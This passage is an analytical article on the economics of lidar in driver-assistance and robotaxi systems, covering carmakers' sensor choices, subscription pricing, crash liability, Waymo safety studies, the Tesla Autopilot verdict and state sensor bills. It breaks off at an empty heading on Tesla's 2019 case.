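On a 150,000-yuan car with an assumed gross margin of 15 per cent, the gross profit per car, *g*, is 22,500 yuan. If the carmaker adds a 1,100-yuan lidar without raising the price, sales have to grow by about 5 per cent to keep total gross profit the same. Cutting the price by 1,100 yuan instead would make the car 0.7 per cent cheaper, which few buyers would notice.

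Once rivals also add lidar, no carmaker gains sales and each earns 1,100 yuan less per car. Chinese carmakers' profits were about 4 per cent of revenue in 2025, or 6,000 yuan on this car, so the lidar would take nearly a fifth of that profit. A carmaker cannot easily remove lidar alone, because its car would then look worse than the others on the specification sheet. Competition can therefore spread lidar even when carmakers as a group would earn more without it.

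Lidars for a car's sides are cheaper still. 电科技网 puts Hesai's average lidar price in the first quarter of 2026 at 1,441 yuan, and the price of simple short-range units at about 700 yuan. A carmaker whose rivals all have one lidar can therefore afford to add more and advertise three or four.

Hesai puts the share of electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold in China in 2024 that had lidar at 24 per cent, which looks high. Hesai and RoboSense shipped just under a million car lidars that year, and Chinese buyers bought about 11 million of these vehicles. Even if the two companies made only three fifths of all car lidars, the share would have been about 15 per cent.

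About 16 per cent of new cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had lidar, according to a rough estimate based on two suppliers' sales. RoboSense sold 436,600 car lidars and Hesai about 1.1 million lidars of all kinds. If three quarters of Hesai's went into cars, and the two companies supplied two thirds of the market, carmakers bought about 1.9 million. At 1.2 lidars a car, that would be enough for about 1.6 million of the 10 million cars sold. The two shares and the sales total are assumptions, and the true proportion of cars with lidar could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a fifth.

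### XPeng's move to cameras

XPeng was one of the first companies to sell a car with lidar, the P5 of 2021, which had two units. It later put two on the better versions of its G6 and G9. In November 2024 it launched the P7+ without lidar, at a starting price of 186,800 yuan, and it has since removed lidar from the rest of its cars.

XPeng's main stated reason for removing lidar is faster reaction. Yuan Tingting, who runs its robotaxi business, wrote in 2025 that the change simplified the computation and cut the system's response time almost in half, according to 何 and 焦 (2026), in *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案*. XPeng has published little about how it measured this. If the delay fell from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds, a car at 120 kilometres an hour would start braking 5 metres earlier. A lidar that detected a dark obstacle 20 metres sooner would outweigh that gain, so faster reaction justifies removing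 lidar on its own only if the cameras detect hazards at nearly the same distance.

XPeng has now done the same with IRON, a humanoid robot that it plans to start mass-producing on January 1, 2027. An employee told 何 and 焦 that extra sensors raise the cost of calibration. A slight difference in where workers mount a sensor causes little trouble on one demonstration robot but becomes a serious problem in mass production. Another person familiar with the robot said lidar was expensive and its data kept conflicting with that of other sensors. Karpathy made nearly the same arguments about Tesla.

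According to the article, scale matters most. XPeng expects a camera-only model to improve faster as more machines send back data. Simulating realistic colour images for training takes more computing than simulating distances, but XPeng has 30,000 processors for its driving software alone. The company therefore spends more in its data centres to save money on each machine it builds.

Two lidars at RoboSense's average price in early 2025 cost about 5,400 yuan, nearly 3 per cent of the price of an XPeng P7+. Fitting one lidar to each of the 429,000 cars XPeng delivered in 2025 would cost about $70 million a year at the prices carmakers paid RoboSense in 2026. Running 30,000 processors all year costs about $526 million, assuming $2 an hour for each. If leaving out lidar forces XPeng to use 15 per cent more computing, the extra computing would cost more than the lidars.

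XPeng's deliveries more than doubled in 2025 despite the change, though much of the growth came from a cheap model, the MONA M03, whose buyers would probably not have paid for lidar anyway. XPeng has also begun to copy Tesla's business model. Its customer service told 凤凰网 that it expects to charge new buyers a subscription for its driving software from the second quarter of 2027, though it has not set a price. Low hardware costs will then matter more to XPeng, since not every owner will subscribe.

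NIO, which makes more expensive electric cars, already charges a subscription for the software on cars that have lidar. On the ES6 it costs 380 yuan a month. In China, then, a monthly fee alone does not show whether a company's cars have lidar.

### Rivian buys the sensor before it can sell the feature

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, announced in December 2025 that later versions of its R2 would have a forward-facing lidar. Its hardware chief, Vidya Rajagopalan, attributed the decision to lower cost and better sensors, according to Fortune (2025). Rivian also designed its own processor, RAP1, to replace chips from outside suppliers.

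Rivian first promised lidar for late 2026, but in September it said that employees would get it by the end of the year and customers in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Rivian*). R2 deliveries began in June without lidar, and the launch version was priced at about $58,000.

Rivian's head of investor relations, Chip Newcom, said that a lidar now costs "a few hundred dollars". Rivian counts the sensor among the costs of building the car, so any profit on its driving software will look higher than if it charged the sensor to the software. *Rivian Says Gen 3 Autonomy Hardware Will Cost Less Than Gen 2* (Castillo, 2026) reports that the new hardware comes in two levels. The lower level costs less than today's hardware, and the higher one costs about the same or slightly more. If the higher level includes the lidar, savings from Rivian's own chip offset most of the sensor's cost.

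Rivian earns money from this hardware through Autonomy+, driving software that costs $2,500 once or $49.99 a month, about half of what Tesla charges. At $300 a lidar, each additional $2,500 sale covers the lidar in about eight cars, so lidar would pay for itself if it persuaded another 12 per cent of R2 buyers to buy the software outright, before counting the cost of providing the software.

Rivian's head of autonomy, James Philbin, said in May that he expected no noticeable difference between cars with and without lidar for some time (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian LiDAR and RAP1*). Rivian will broadly launch hands-free driving from one address to another in 2027, and cars without lidar will be capable of it. Letting drivers look away from the road will require further software and approval for particular conditions. A Rivian spokesperson told InsideEVs that lidar's first benefits would be better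 detection of distant objects and a clearer display for the driver. Rivian also wants to use lidar data to train the software for its cars without the sensor. Its robotaxi agreement with the ride-hailing company Uber gives it another possible source of income from a car with lidar.

Rivian has been more careful than Tesla about what it promises. It told InsideEVs that it had no plans to retrofit early R2s, and it had never promised those buyers a lidar. It states on an October support page that buying Autonomy+ or delaying delivery does not guarantee one. This protects Rivian from the claims that Tesla now faces over its older computers. But when Rivian announces a better car in advance, some buyers will wait for it. If 1,000 people postponed buying a $58,000 R2 for a year, Rivian would delay $58 million in sales, equal to the price of about 190,000 lidars at $300 each.

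### GM starts with its most expensive car

GM's existing system, Super Cruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera checks that they are watching the road. GM builds the maps with lidar, but customers' cars have none. GM (2025) announced in October that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, first on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV that costs about $130,000. The new system will combine lidar, radar and cameras (Electrek, 2025).

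A driver who is reading a message can't act as the backup. Mandi Damman, GM's chief engineer for autonomous vehicles, says in *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028* (Jennings, 2026) that the car will therefore need a second way to steer, brake, compute, sense and supply electrical power. Existing Super Cruise cars can't gain eyes-off driving through an update because they lack this hardware and lidar.

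Sterling Anderson, GM's product chief, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, has rejected Musk's comparison with human eyes. EVMagz quotes him as saying that "the evolutionary analog doesn't work here", because engineers can combine several kinds of sensor. GM inherited engineers and methods from Cruise, the lidar-based robotaxi business that it stopped funding in 2024, and that experience would make sensor fusion easier for GM than for most carmakers.

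GM said in October 2026 that it would extend eyes-off driving to some petrol-engined SUVs and light pickups, but it named no models and gave no dates (EconoTimes, 2026). Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) describes these as GM's best-selling and most profitable vehicles. They can absorb the cost of extra hardware, and their large sales volumes would bring that cost down.

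Super Cruise gives an idea of what GM might earn. The company expects about $400 million in revenue from it in 2026, or about $533 for each of the roughly 750,000 vehicles that can use it, though GM collects part of the money when it sells the car. The $400 million is less than 3 per cent of the $15 billion in operating profit that GM forecasts for the year.

GM has not set a price for eyes-off driving. Suppose it charges $20 a month more than it does for Super Cruise. Over five years at 10 per cent interest, that is worth about $910 today per subscriber. If every buyer subscribed, the extra revenue would cover $910 of added hardware per car, but at 40 per cent it would cover only $364. That is less than the cost of a $500 lidar, even before adding backup brakes and steering. GM would then need to charge more for the subscription, persuade more buyers to subscribe, or find buyers willing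 to pay more for the car.

### Volvo's unused lidar

In 2022, Volvo presented the EX90, a large electric SUV that costs about $80,000, with a Luminar lidar as standard equipment. The company described the sensor as a safety feature and a step towards unsupervised driving. When customers got their cars in 2024, the lidar was on the roof but did not yet help the car drive. Volvo said it would start using the lidar after later software updates.

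Volvo removed the lidar from the EX90 for the 2026 model year, citing supply-chain risk and Luminar's failure to meet its contract. According to Luminar's bankruptcy filings, Volvo raised its estimated need to 1.1 million sensors, then cut that estimate by about three quarters after Luminar had spent heavily to prepare for the larger number.

Luminar's sensor cost $500 to $1,000, at most about 1.3 per cent of the car's price, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why Volvo dropped it. Volvo could remove it easily because no working feature depended on it. GM's lidar will be much harder to remove, because drivers who read at the wheel will notice if the system stops working.

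### What Mercedes learned about demand

Mercedes-Benz has the longest experience selling eyes-off driving. Its Drive Pilot system went on sale in Germany in May 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It used lidar, cameras, radar and a road-wetness sensor, and cost about €6,000 on an S-Class, including tax. Mercedes launched it in the United States in 2023 for $2,500 a year.

Drivers could use Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, only on approved motorways in good conditions. At first it worked only below 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 in early 2025, but left Drive Pilot out of the renewed S-Class in January 2026. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that demand had been too low to justify its cost. Mercedes instead began to promote a Level 2 system that uses cameras and radar but no lidar, also steers on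 city streets, and costs $3,950 for three years in the United States. Hesai's work with Mercedes on another Level 3 system suggests that Mercedes still expects to return to Level 3 driving.

An owner who spends half an hour in slow motorway traffic on each of 250 working days has 125 hours a year in which Drive Pilot might help. If darkness, rain and unsuitable roads rule out two thirds of those hours, 42 remain, and a $2,500 annual subscription works out at about $60 an hour. Weak sales of Drive Pilot show that a small amount of Level 3 driving is hard to sell, even to people who spend more than €100,000 on a car. There may still be demand for a Level 3 system that works at full motorway speed, because drivers could use it for far more of the journey.

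The table compares what buyers pay over five years, using the published prices.

| Product | Lidar on the car | Price | Five-year total | Driver may look away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto, all versions of the L6 | Yes | Included | $0 | No |
| BYD, God's Eye B hardware on a C car | Yes | 12,000 yuan once | About $1,800 | No |
| Rivian Autonomy+ | From 2027 | $2,500 once | $2,500 | Not yet |
| NIO ES6 | Yes | 380 yuan a month | About $3,400 | No |
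| Tesla FSD, United States | No | $99 a month | $5,940 | No |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Yes | $2,500 a year | $12,500 | Yes, in slow traffic |

Tesla charges the most of any Level 2 product in the table, and its cars have no lidar. Mercedes's new Level 2 system also has no lidar and costs somewhat more, about $6,600 over five years at its three-year rate. Buyers seem to pay for how much of the driving the software does, and few ask which sensors it uses. Prices in China are low because carmakers there can hardly charge for what a rival includes free.

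### What surveys say about eyes-off driving

Surveys suggest higher demand than Mercedes found. In a 2021 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, a quarter of respondents said they were very likely to choose an advanced automated-driving feature in their next car. Two thirds of those, one respondent in six overall, said they would pay $10,000, or an equivalent subscription, for a system that drove the car on motorways. If the same share of buyers did pay, a carmaker would collect about $1,670 per car built, enough to put a lidar and some of the backup hardware on every car.

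An earlier study gives reason for caution. Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017) asked 1,260 Americans to choose between hypothetical cars with different features and prices. The average household was willing to pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. The difference is only $1,400, and eyes-off driving falls somewhere between the two. Some people would have paid more than $10,000, and many would have paid nothing. This variation favours offering the feature as an option on expensive cars, which is roughly what GM plans to do first.

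Both surveys recorded stated intentions, and few respondents had ever ridden in a self-driving car. The growth in Tesla's FSD customers since its price cuts suggests that price matters too.

Some in the industry expect demand to jump when drivers can look away. In *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026), Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, argues that buyers will then be more willing to pay because they get some of their time back. The argument is sensible, but he offers no sales figures for it, and the only carmaker with several years of Level 3 sales has withdrawn its product. He also expects a group of carmakers to launch motorway systems around 2028. Until then, it will be uncertain whether buyers will pay enough to justify spending on lidar for eyes-off driving.

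### Suppliers that leave the choice to the carmaker

Many carmakers buy their driving systems from suppliers, whose interests differ from theirs. One supplier, Mobileye, sells a range of systems that use more sensors as they automate more of the driving. The basic product is a chip with software that monitors the road through one front camera and supports functions such as emergency braking. Mobileye shipped about 29 million systems in 2024 and reports an average price of around $50, which mostly reflects this basic product. SuperVision adds cameras all round the car for hands-free driving at Level 2. Chauffeur, which Audi plans to use, adds lidar and more capable radar so that the driver can look away. Mobileye Drive is for robotaxis. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD van, which uses it, carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars.

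Mobileye earns more from each higher level of automation but pays for few of the extra sensors, since carmakers usually buy those separately. It does not publish a price for Chauffeur, but if it charged $2,000, one car would bring in the same revenue as 40 basic systems. Mobileye therefore has a reason to recommend more automation, and with it more sensors, whereas a carmaker that sells cheap cars would rather use only cameras.

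Mobileye spent years developing its own lidar, then closed the project in 2024. It said that other companies' lidars had become cheaper faster than it had expected, and that its own cameras and radar had improved. The project cost about $60 million a year. Once a carmaker could buy a suitable lidar for a few hundred dollars, Mobileye had little to gain from making one.

Selling more advanced systems also carries a risk for the supplier. Zeekr, the Chinese brand that bought most of the early SuperVision systems, has since switched to its own software. Carmakers that want to charge for driving features have a reason to develop them in-house, because a supplier's fee reduces what they earn from each subscription.

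Wayve sells carmakers such as Nissan something closer to a licence. In September 2025 Nissan demonstrated a prototype that ran Wayve's software with 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar, and it plans to sell the system in Japan in its 2027 financial year. The system is Level 2, so the driver will still have to watch the road. Nissan chose to include the lidar, and Wayve adapted its software to it.

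Neither Wayve nor Nissan has published the price that Nissan will pay. If Wayve earns a fee for each car, it also benefits from cheap sensors, because Nissan may equip fewer models if lidar is expensive. Supporting any sensor set adds to Wayve's costs, because it has to collect or simulate training data for each new arrangement of cameras, radars and lidars. It can spread that cost only over the cars that use the same arrangement.

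XPeng may soon have a financial reason to support lidar, which it left out of its own cars. TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026) reports that the company wants to supply other carmakers with the processors it designed for its camera-only cars. Some of those carmakers will want lidar on their cars.

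## Who pays for crashes, and what regulators require

Leaving out a sensor saves a company money on every car. If the car then hits something the sensor would have detected, who pays depends on how the company earns its money. When an owner uses Level 2 software, the law usually holds the owner responsible as the driver, and the owner's insurer pays. A robotaxi has no human driver, so the company that runs it pays. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written for a US Senate committee, treats companies that deploy automated cars as the drivers of those cars.

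A sensor pays for itself through safety when

*w* × *p* × *C* > *k*,

where *C* is what crashes cost per mile without the sensor, *p* is the fraction of that cost the sensor would prevent, *w* is the share of the cost that falls on the company, and *k* is the sensor's own cost per mile. Two companies could agree about *p*, which is an engineering question, and still choose different sensors because they face a different *w*.

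### The company's share of the cost

For a ride company, *w* is close to 1 because the company pays claims itself or pays premiums based on its record. The exception is crashes that other people cause, which are common. In a Waymo report on its first million driverless miles, cited by Contrary Research, 55 per cent of incidents involved human drivers running into stationary Waymo cars.

For a carmaker that sells Level 2 software, *w* is small because the drivers' insurers settle most crashes between themselves. Sales contracts can reduce it further. Smith points out that the victims of a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida could sue Tesla in court only because they weren't Tesla customers, whose contracts require private arbitration. Tesla's own insurance business raises *w*. In the US states where it insures drivers, Tesla pays for some crashes even when the driver is at fault, though it can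 recover the money through premiums.

Eyes-off driving raises *w* for the miles when the driver may look away. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused while driving. This gave it a reason to fit lidar, one that a Level 2 maker does not have. A supplier such as Mobileye can also face claims, but its contracts with carmakers largely determine how they split the cost.

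*An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026), a New York State Assembly bill on driverless cars, would make the owner liable for traffic violations the car commits. Tesla would then pay the fines for Cybercabs in its own fleet, but private buyers would pay the fines for Cybercabs it sold them, even though Tesla wrote the software and chose the cameras.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best insurance evidence is a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, published in December 2024. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas, using a database of 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance. Waymo had nine and two, matching the reductions of 88 and 92 per cent that Contrary Research reports. Compared with newer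 human-driven cars, many with features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

Liability claims are a good measure here, since people mostly make them against the party they think is at fault. But two injury claims is a small number, and a fleet with a true average of seven could have had only two by chance. Seven claims would be a reduction of 73 per cent.

A larger study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported human crashes on the same kinds of road, adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars were in two crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 13, a reduction of 85 per cent with a margin of error from 39 to 99 per cent. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell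 by 92 per cent and with cyclists by 82 per cent. The study left out freeways. Supporters of robotaxis now quote a higher figure. A speaker in New Jersey's debate put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91 per cent, according to the local radio station New Jersey 101.5.

Neither study isolates the effect of lidar. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars are never drunk, tired or on the phone, and they also have detailed maps, remote staff and a limited service area. To measure *p*, someone would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without the extra sensors, and nobody has published such a test. Waymo has instead shown individual cases. At a Google conference in May 2025, it presented one in which lidar detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and the camera did not. This is persuasive evidence that lidar can help in dust, but Waymo chose the case, so it may not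 be typical.

Tesla's figures don't provide the missing evidence. Its claim that cars on Autopilot go seven times as far between crashes as the US average is based on data that combine Autopilot with FSD, come largely from motorways and leave out crashes too mild to set off an airbag or tighten a seat belt. Its robotaxis are a fairer comparison, but they have driven only about 10 million miles. At the rate in the Kusano study, human drivers would have about 2.3 serious crashes over that distance, with a one-in-ten chance of having none, so even a perfect record so far would not show that Tesla's cameras match Waymo's sensors.

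### What the sum comes to

The Swiss Re claim counts give a low estimate of *C*. Assuming an average property claim of $6,000 and an average injury claim of $27,000, the human drivers' claims come to $1.17 million over 25.3 million miles, or 4.6 cents a mile. NHTSA estimated that American crashes in 2019 cost $340 billion in medical care, lost work, repairs, traffic delays and other economic losses, or $1.37 trillion including the value of lost life and health. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles that year, so the two totals come to 10.4 and 42 cents a mile.

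The table shows how much of the crash cost a sensor must prevent to pay for itself. It uses twelve years at 12,000 miles a year for private cars and five years at 50,000 miles a year for taxis. The 5 per cent share for a Level 2 maker is an assumption.

| Sensor and car | Share the company pays | *C* = 4.6 cents | *C* = 10.4 cents | *C* = 42 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's extra sensors, taxi (6.5 cents a mile) | 100% | Cannot pay | 62% | 15% |
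| One $200 lidar, taxi (0.11 cents) | 100% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| One $200 lidar, private car (0.24 cents) | 5% | Cannot pay | 47% | 12% |
| One $200 lidar, private car (0.24 cents) | 100% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Waymo's full sensor set costs more than it would save in ordinary insurance claims, even if it prevented every one of them. It does pay for itself if the company has to bear something closer to the full human cost of crashes, as it may when a jury decides. The two rows for the private car matter more. The sensor, car and road are the same in both, but the lidar has to prevent 47 per cent of the crash cost in one and 2.3 per cent in the other, because the rows differ in who pays for the crashes.

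The table overstates the savings from extra sensors because it uses human drivers' crash costs. The right baseline is a driverless car with cameras alone, and the better its software, the less extra sensors can save. If cameras and good software already prevented 80 per cent of the 10.4 cents, only 2.1 cents would be left to save. Waymo's sensor set could not then pay for itself, but a $200 lidar on a taxi would need to prevent only about 5 per cent of the remaining costs to do so.

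Losing permission to operate may cost a company more than all its crash claims. In 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators a video of the first collision without mentioning the dragging, and later paid a criminal fine of $500,000. The fine was small compared with the cost of having its operations suspended, and GM stopped funding the business in 2024.

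At 567,000 rides a week, with $8 left from each fare after running costs, a four-week suspension of Waymo's whole service would cost the company about $18 million. The extra sensors on its 4,000 cars cost $13 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they averted one such suspension every 17 months. However, Smith's account of Cruise suggests that a suspension doesn't always lead companies to change their hardware. He had assumed that every company would redesign its cars to detect what was underneath them, but Waymo's cars later killed a cat and a dog.

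### The Autopilot verdict

A Level 2 maker's share can be much larger than 5 per cent in a single case. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

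In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, but Tesla still owed $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

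The two sides argued over whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that kind of road and how well it kept drivers attentive. The jury did not fault Tesla for leaving out lidar. The car, a 2019 Model S, had a forward radar as well as cameras. Tesla's handling of evidence also came up. According to Smith, Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data from the crash, and acknowledged having it only after an independent expert recovered a copy from the car.

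The $243 million verdict against Tesla works out to $148 for each of the 1.64 million cars it delivered in 2025. One such verdict a year would therefore cost less than putting a $200 lidar on every car, even if the lidar would have prevented the crash, but two a year would cost more. Without the punitive damages, one verdict would cost $26 a car, so most of the financial pressure comes from the damages that Tesla's supporters most want to reduce.

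Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, and the case was still pending in August 2026. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That reduction would leave Tesla owing about $170 million.

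The brief that matters most for sensors came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber says it opposes a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". An association of car and property insurers also signed the brief (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). If the court accepts the argument, American carmakers will face less risk of being held liable by a jury for leaving out lidar, because most American cars don't have it.

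If the verdict stands, cheap lidar increases the legal risk for makers that leave it out. In many US states, a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. That was hard to argue when a lidar cost $75,000 and is much easier at $200. Cheaper lidar can therefore raise *w* as well as lower *k*.

### FSD in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust concerns sensors more directly. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. According to Electrek, this is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, and the agency typically completes it within 18 months. The number of crashes in the case has risen from four to nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is looking at six more. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

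Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver, and NHTSA suspects that it fails to do so in time. The alleged defect is this failure, not the lack of a lidar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

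This undercuts the reason for holding the driver responsible. A driver can act as the backup sensor only if they know that the main one has failed. A driver watching the road may see the fog without knowing that FSD has stopped detecting the car in front.

Tesla developed the warning software when it began dropping radar in 2021. It started work on an improved version on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA about gaps in its data, which the agency believes could have led Tesla to under-report crashes.

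On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for all emails, tests and meeting notes connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It has not published the document, so the title should be interpreted with care. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and requested any comparison of the system's performance before and after the switch to cameras. Tesla's answers could include the unpublished comparison that Karpathy described and, if made public, provide the first real evidence on *p* for radar. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep other answers confidential, including those about its first robotaxis.

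A recall doesn't have to involve new hardware. Tesla responded to an earlier NHTSA investigation, into whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, with a software update to 2 million cars in December 2023. It could send another update that warns drivers earlier or makes FSD hand over control when visibility is poor. Fitting lidar to 3.2 million cars at the assumed $3,000 each would cost $9.6 billion, so Tesla has a strong financial incentive to choose a software remedy. But FSD would be worth less to subscribers if it handed over control in every fog bank.

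### Rules that set a result

Regulators can influence a manufacturer's choice of sensors in two ways. They can set a performance standard for the car and let the manufacturer find the cheapest sensors that meet it, or they can require particular kinds of sensor.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA completed in 2024, sets performance requirements and lets carmakers choose the sensors. A new car must stop without touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and it must detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. A carmaker can use cameras alone if they pass the night tests, or add radar or lidar if they don't. NHTSA gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply and estimated the cost at about $23 a car, since most new cars already have much of the equipment. The industry's main trade association thought the standard too demanding and went to court in January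 2025 to overturn it.

China has taken the same approach to driver assistance. After the Xiaomi crash of March 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do. That September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 cars, planned to apply from 2027. The draft sets driving tests and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention, but does not require lidar. Hard night tests would still put more pressure on camera-only makers such as XPeng and Tesla than on makers that already use lidar.

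Results are much harder to test for a driverless car because serious crashes are so rare. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), a bill to set up a three-year trial of driverless cars, would require 50,000 miles on the state's roads with a human in the driver's seat and no major incident that was the car's fault. In that distance, a car has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a once-in-a-million-miles event. Human drivers go more than 4 million miles between serious crashes, so a fairly dangerous system would probably pass.

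### Bills that require more than cameras

The New Jersey bill therefore also regulates the hardware. Each car would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" able to detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while it comes to a safe stop. The bill does not mention lidar or radar, but in practice most companies would need both because ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres.

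Tesla's taxis could not operate under that rule, and the Cybercab would also fail the bill's requirement for manual controls that let a person take over. The sensor rule would not affect FSD in private cars, since it applies only to cars designed to work without a driver. But companies selling partial automation would have to give buyers a written description of what the system can and cannot do, and could not market it as if the car drove itself, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. The New York bill puts a similar requirement into its definition of a fully autonomous vehicle, but it would allow driverless cars only in two counties around Albany and would expire in July 2028. In July, The Next Web described New Jersey as about to become the first state with such a law. That was premature, because the Assembly's version had gone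 to its appropriations committee only in June, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026), a record of state legislation.

The bill's sponsor, Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist who became interested in driverless cars after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. He denies targeting Tesla. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* reports that the bill follows recommendations from SAVE-US, a nonprofit that wants stricter oversight of driverless cars. Koopman supports the sensor requirement and told The Verge that a car would need lidar to run around the clock on most of New Jersey's public roads.

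Tesla has lobbied against the bill directly and through its customers. Its *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* tells owners that the bill "specifically bans Tesla" and asks for a technology-neutral law that judges cars by their results. Owners sent Zwicker's office about 4,000 emails in one day, many from people who wrongly feared losing the driver assistance in their own cars. An opinion piece in the New Jersey Globe similarly objected that the bill would shut out the cheapest and most accessible service.

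Tesla's argument for a neutral law is good in principle. A law that requires two extra sensors would keep out a camera-only car, even if it proved safer than Waymo's, until the legislature changed the law. But Tesla has not offered the state a result it could check. For now, measuring a driverless car's safety takes at least tens of millions of miles, so the state has a practical reason to require a list of parts, which an inspector can verify in an afternoon.

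Waymo gains from the sensor clause whether or not it asked for it, because its cars already comply and those of its closest rival, Tesla, do not. Its public campaign is about safety data. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes Waymo promoting its own research while doctors argue for driverless cars on public health grounds. Waymo and Tesla also share some interests. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reports that both increased their lobbying in Washington before testifying to the Senate in February, as Congress considered a bill that would allow more driverless cars and override some state laws.

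For Tesla, the parts would be the smaller burden of complying. If a lidar and a radar together cost $300, they would add 0.16 cents a mile to the cost of running a taxi. Tesla would also have to retrain software that has learned from video, and explain to owners who bought cars on its 2016 promise why its own taxis need more than cameras. A bill in Washington, D.C., meant to discourage robotaxis from driving empty, would tax them 15 cents a mile, more than twice what Waymo's extra sensors cost per mile.

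Congress could make the state bills irrelevant. US law already bars states from setting their own standard for anything a federal vehicle standard covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard covers what a driverless car must use to detect obstacles. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on the day its service began, but the audit concerns how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The SELF DRIVE Act, which two members of the House drafted in January, would require NHTSA to write a new kind of standard for automated cars. The law firm Sidley expects the bill to have major effects on state and local rules (*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Smith thinks its wording would lead to years of lawsuits over what states may still do.

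Meeting a federal standard might not protect a carmaker from lawsuits. Federal law says that compliance does not excuse a company from liability, but the Supreme Court has applied this unevenly. It blocked a crash victim's suit over a missing airbag because the standard let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. It allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt even though another standard let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt. If NHTSA lets carmakers choose between cameras alone and cameras with lidar, a court will have to decide which ruling applies.

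## Whether the business model explains the choice

In the debate over New Jersey's bill, Tesla asked for a law that leaves the choice of sensors open, while Waymo's public case describes the sensors its own cars carry. Each company argues for rules that suit what it has already built, though each may also believe its own argument. The way a company earns money predicts its sensors in most cases, but not for Tesla's taxis or several carmakers, so revenue alone does not decide the choice.

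### Tesla's case in 2019

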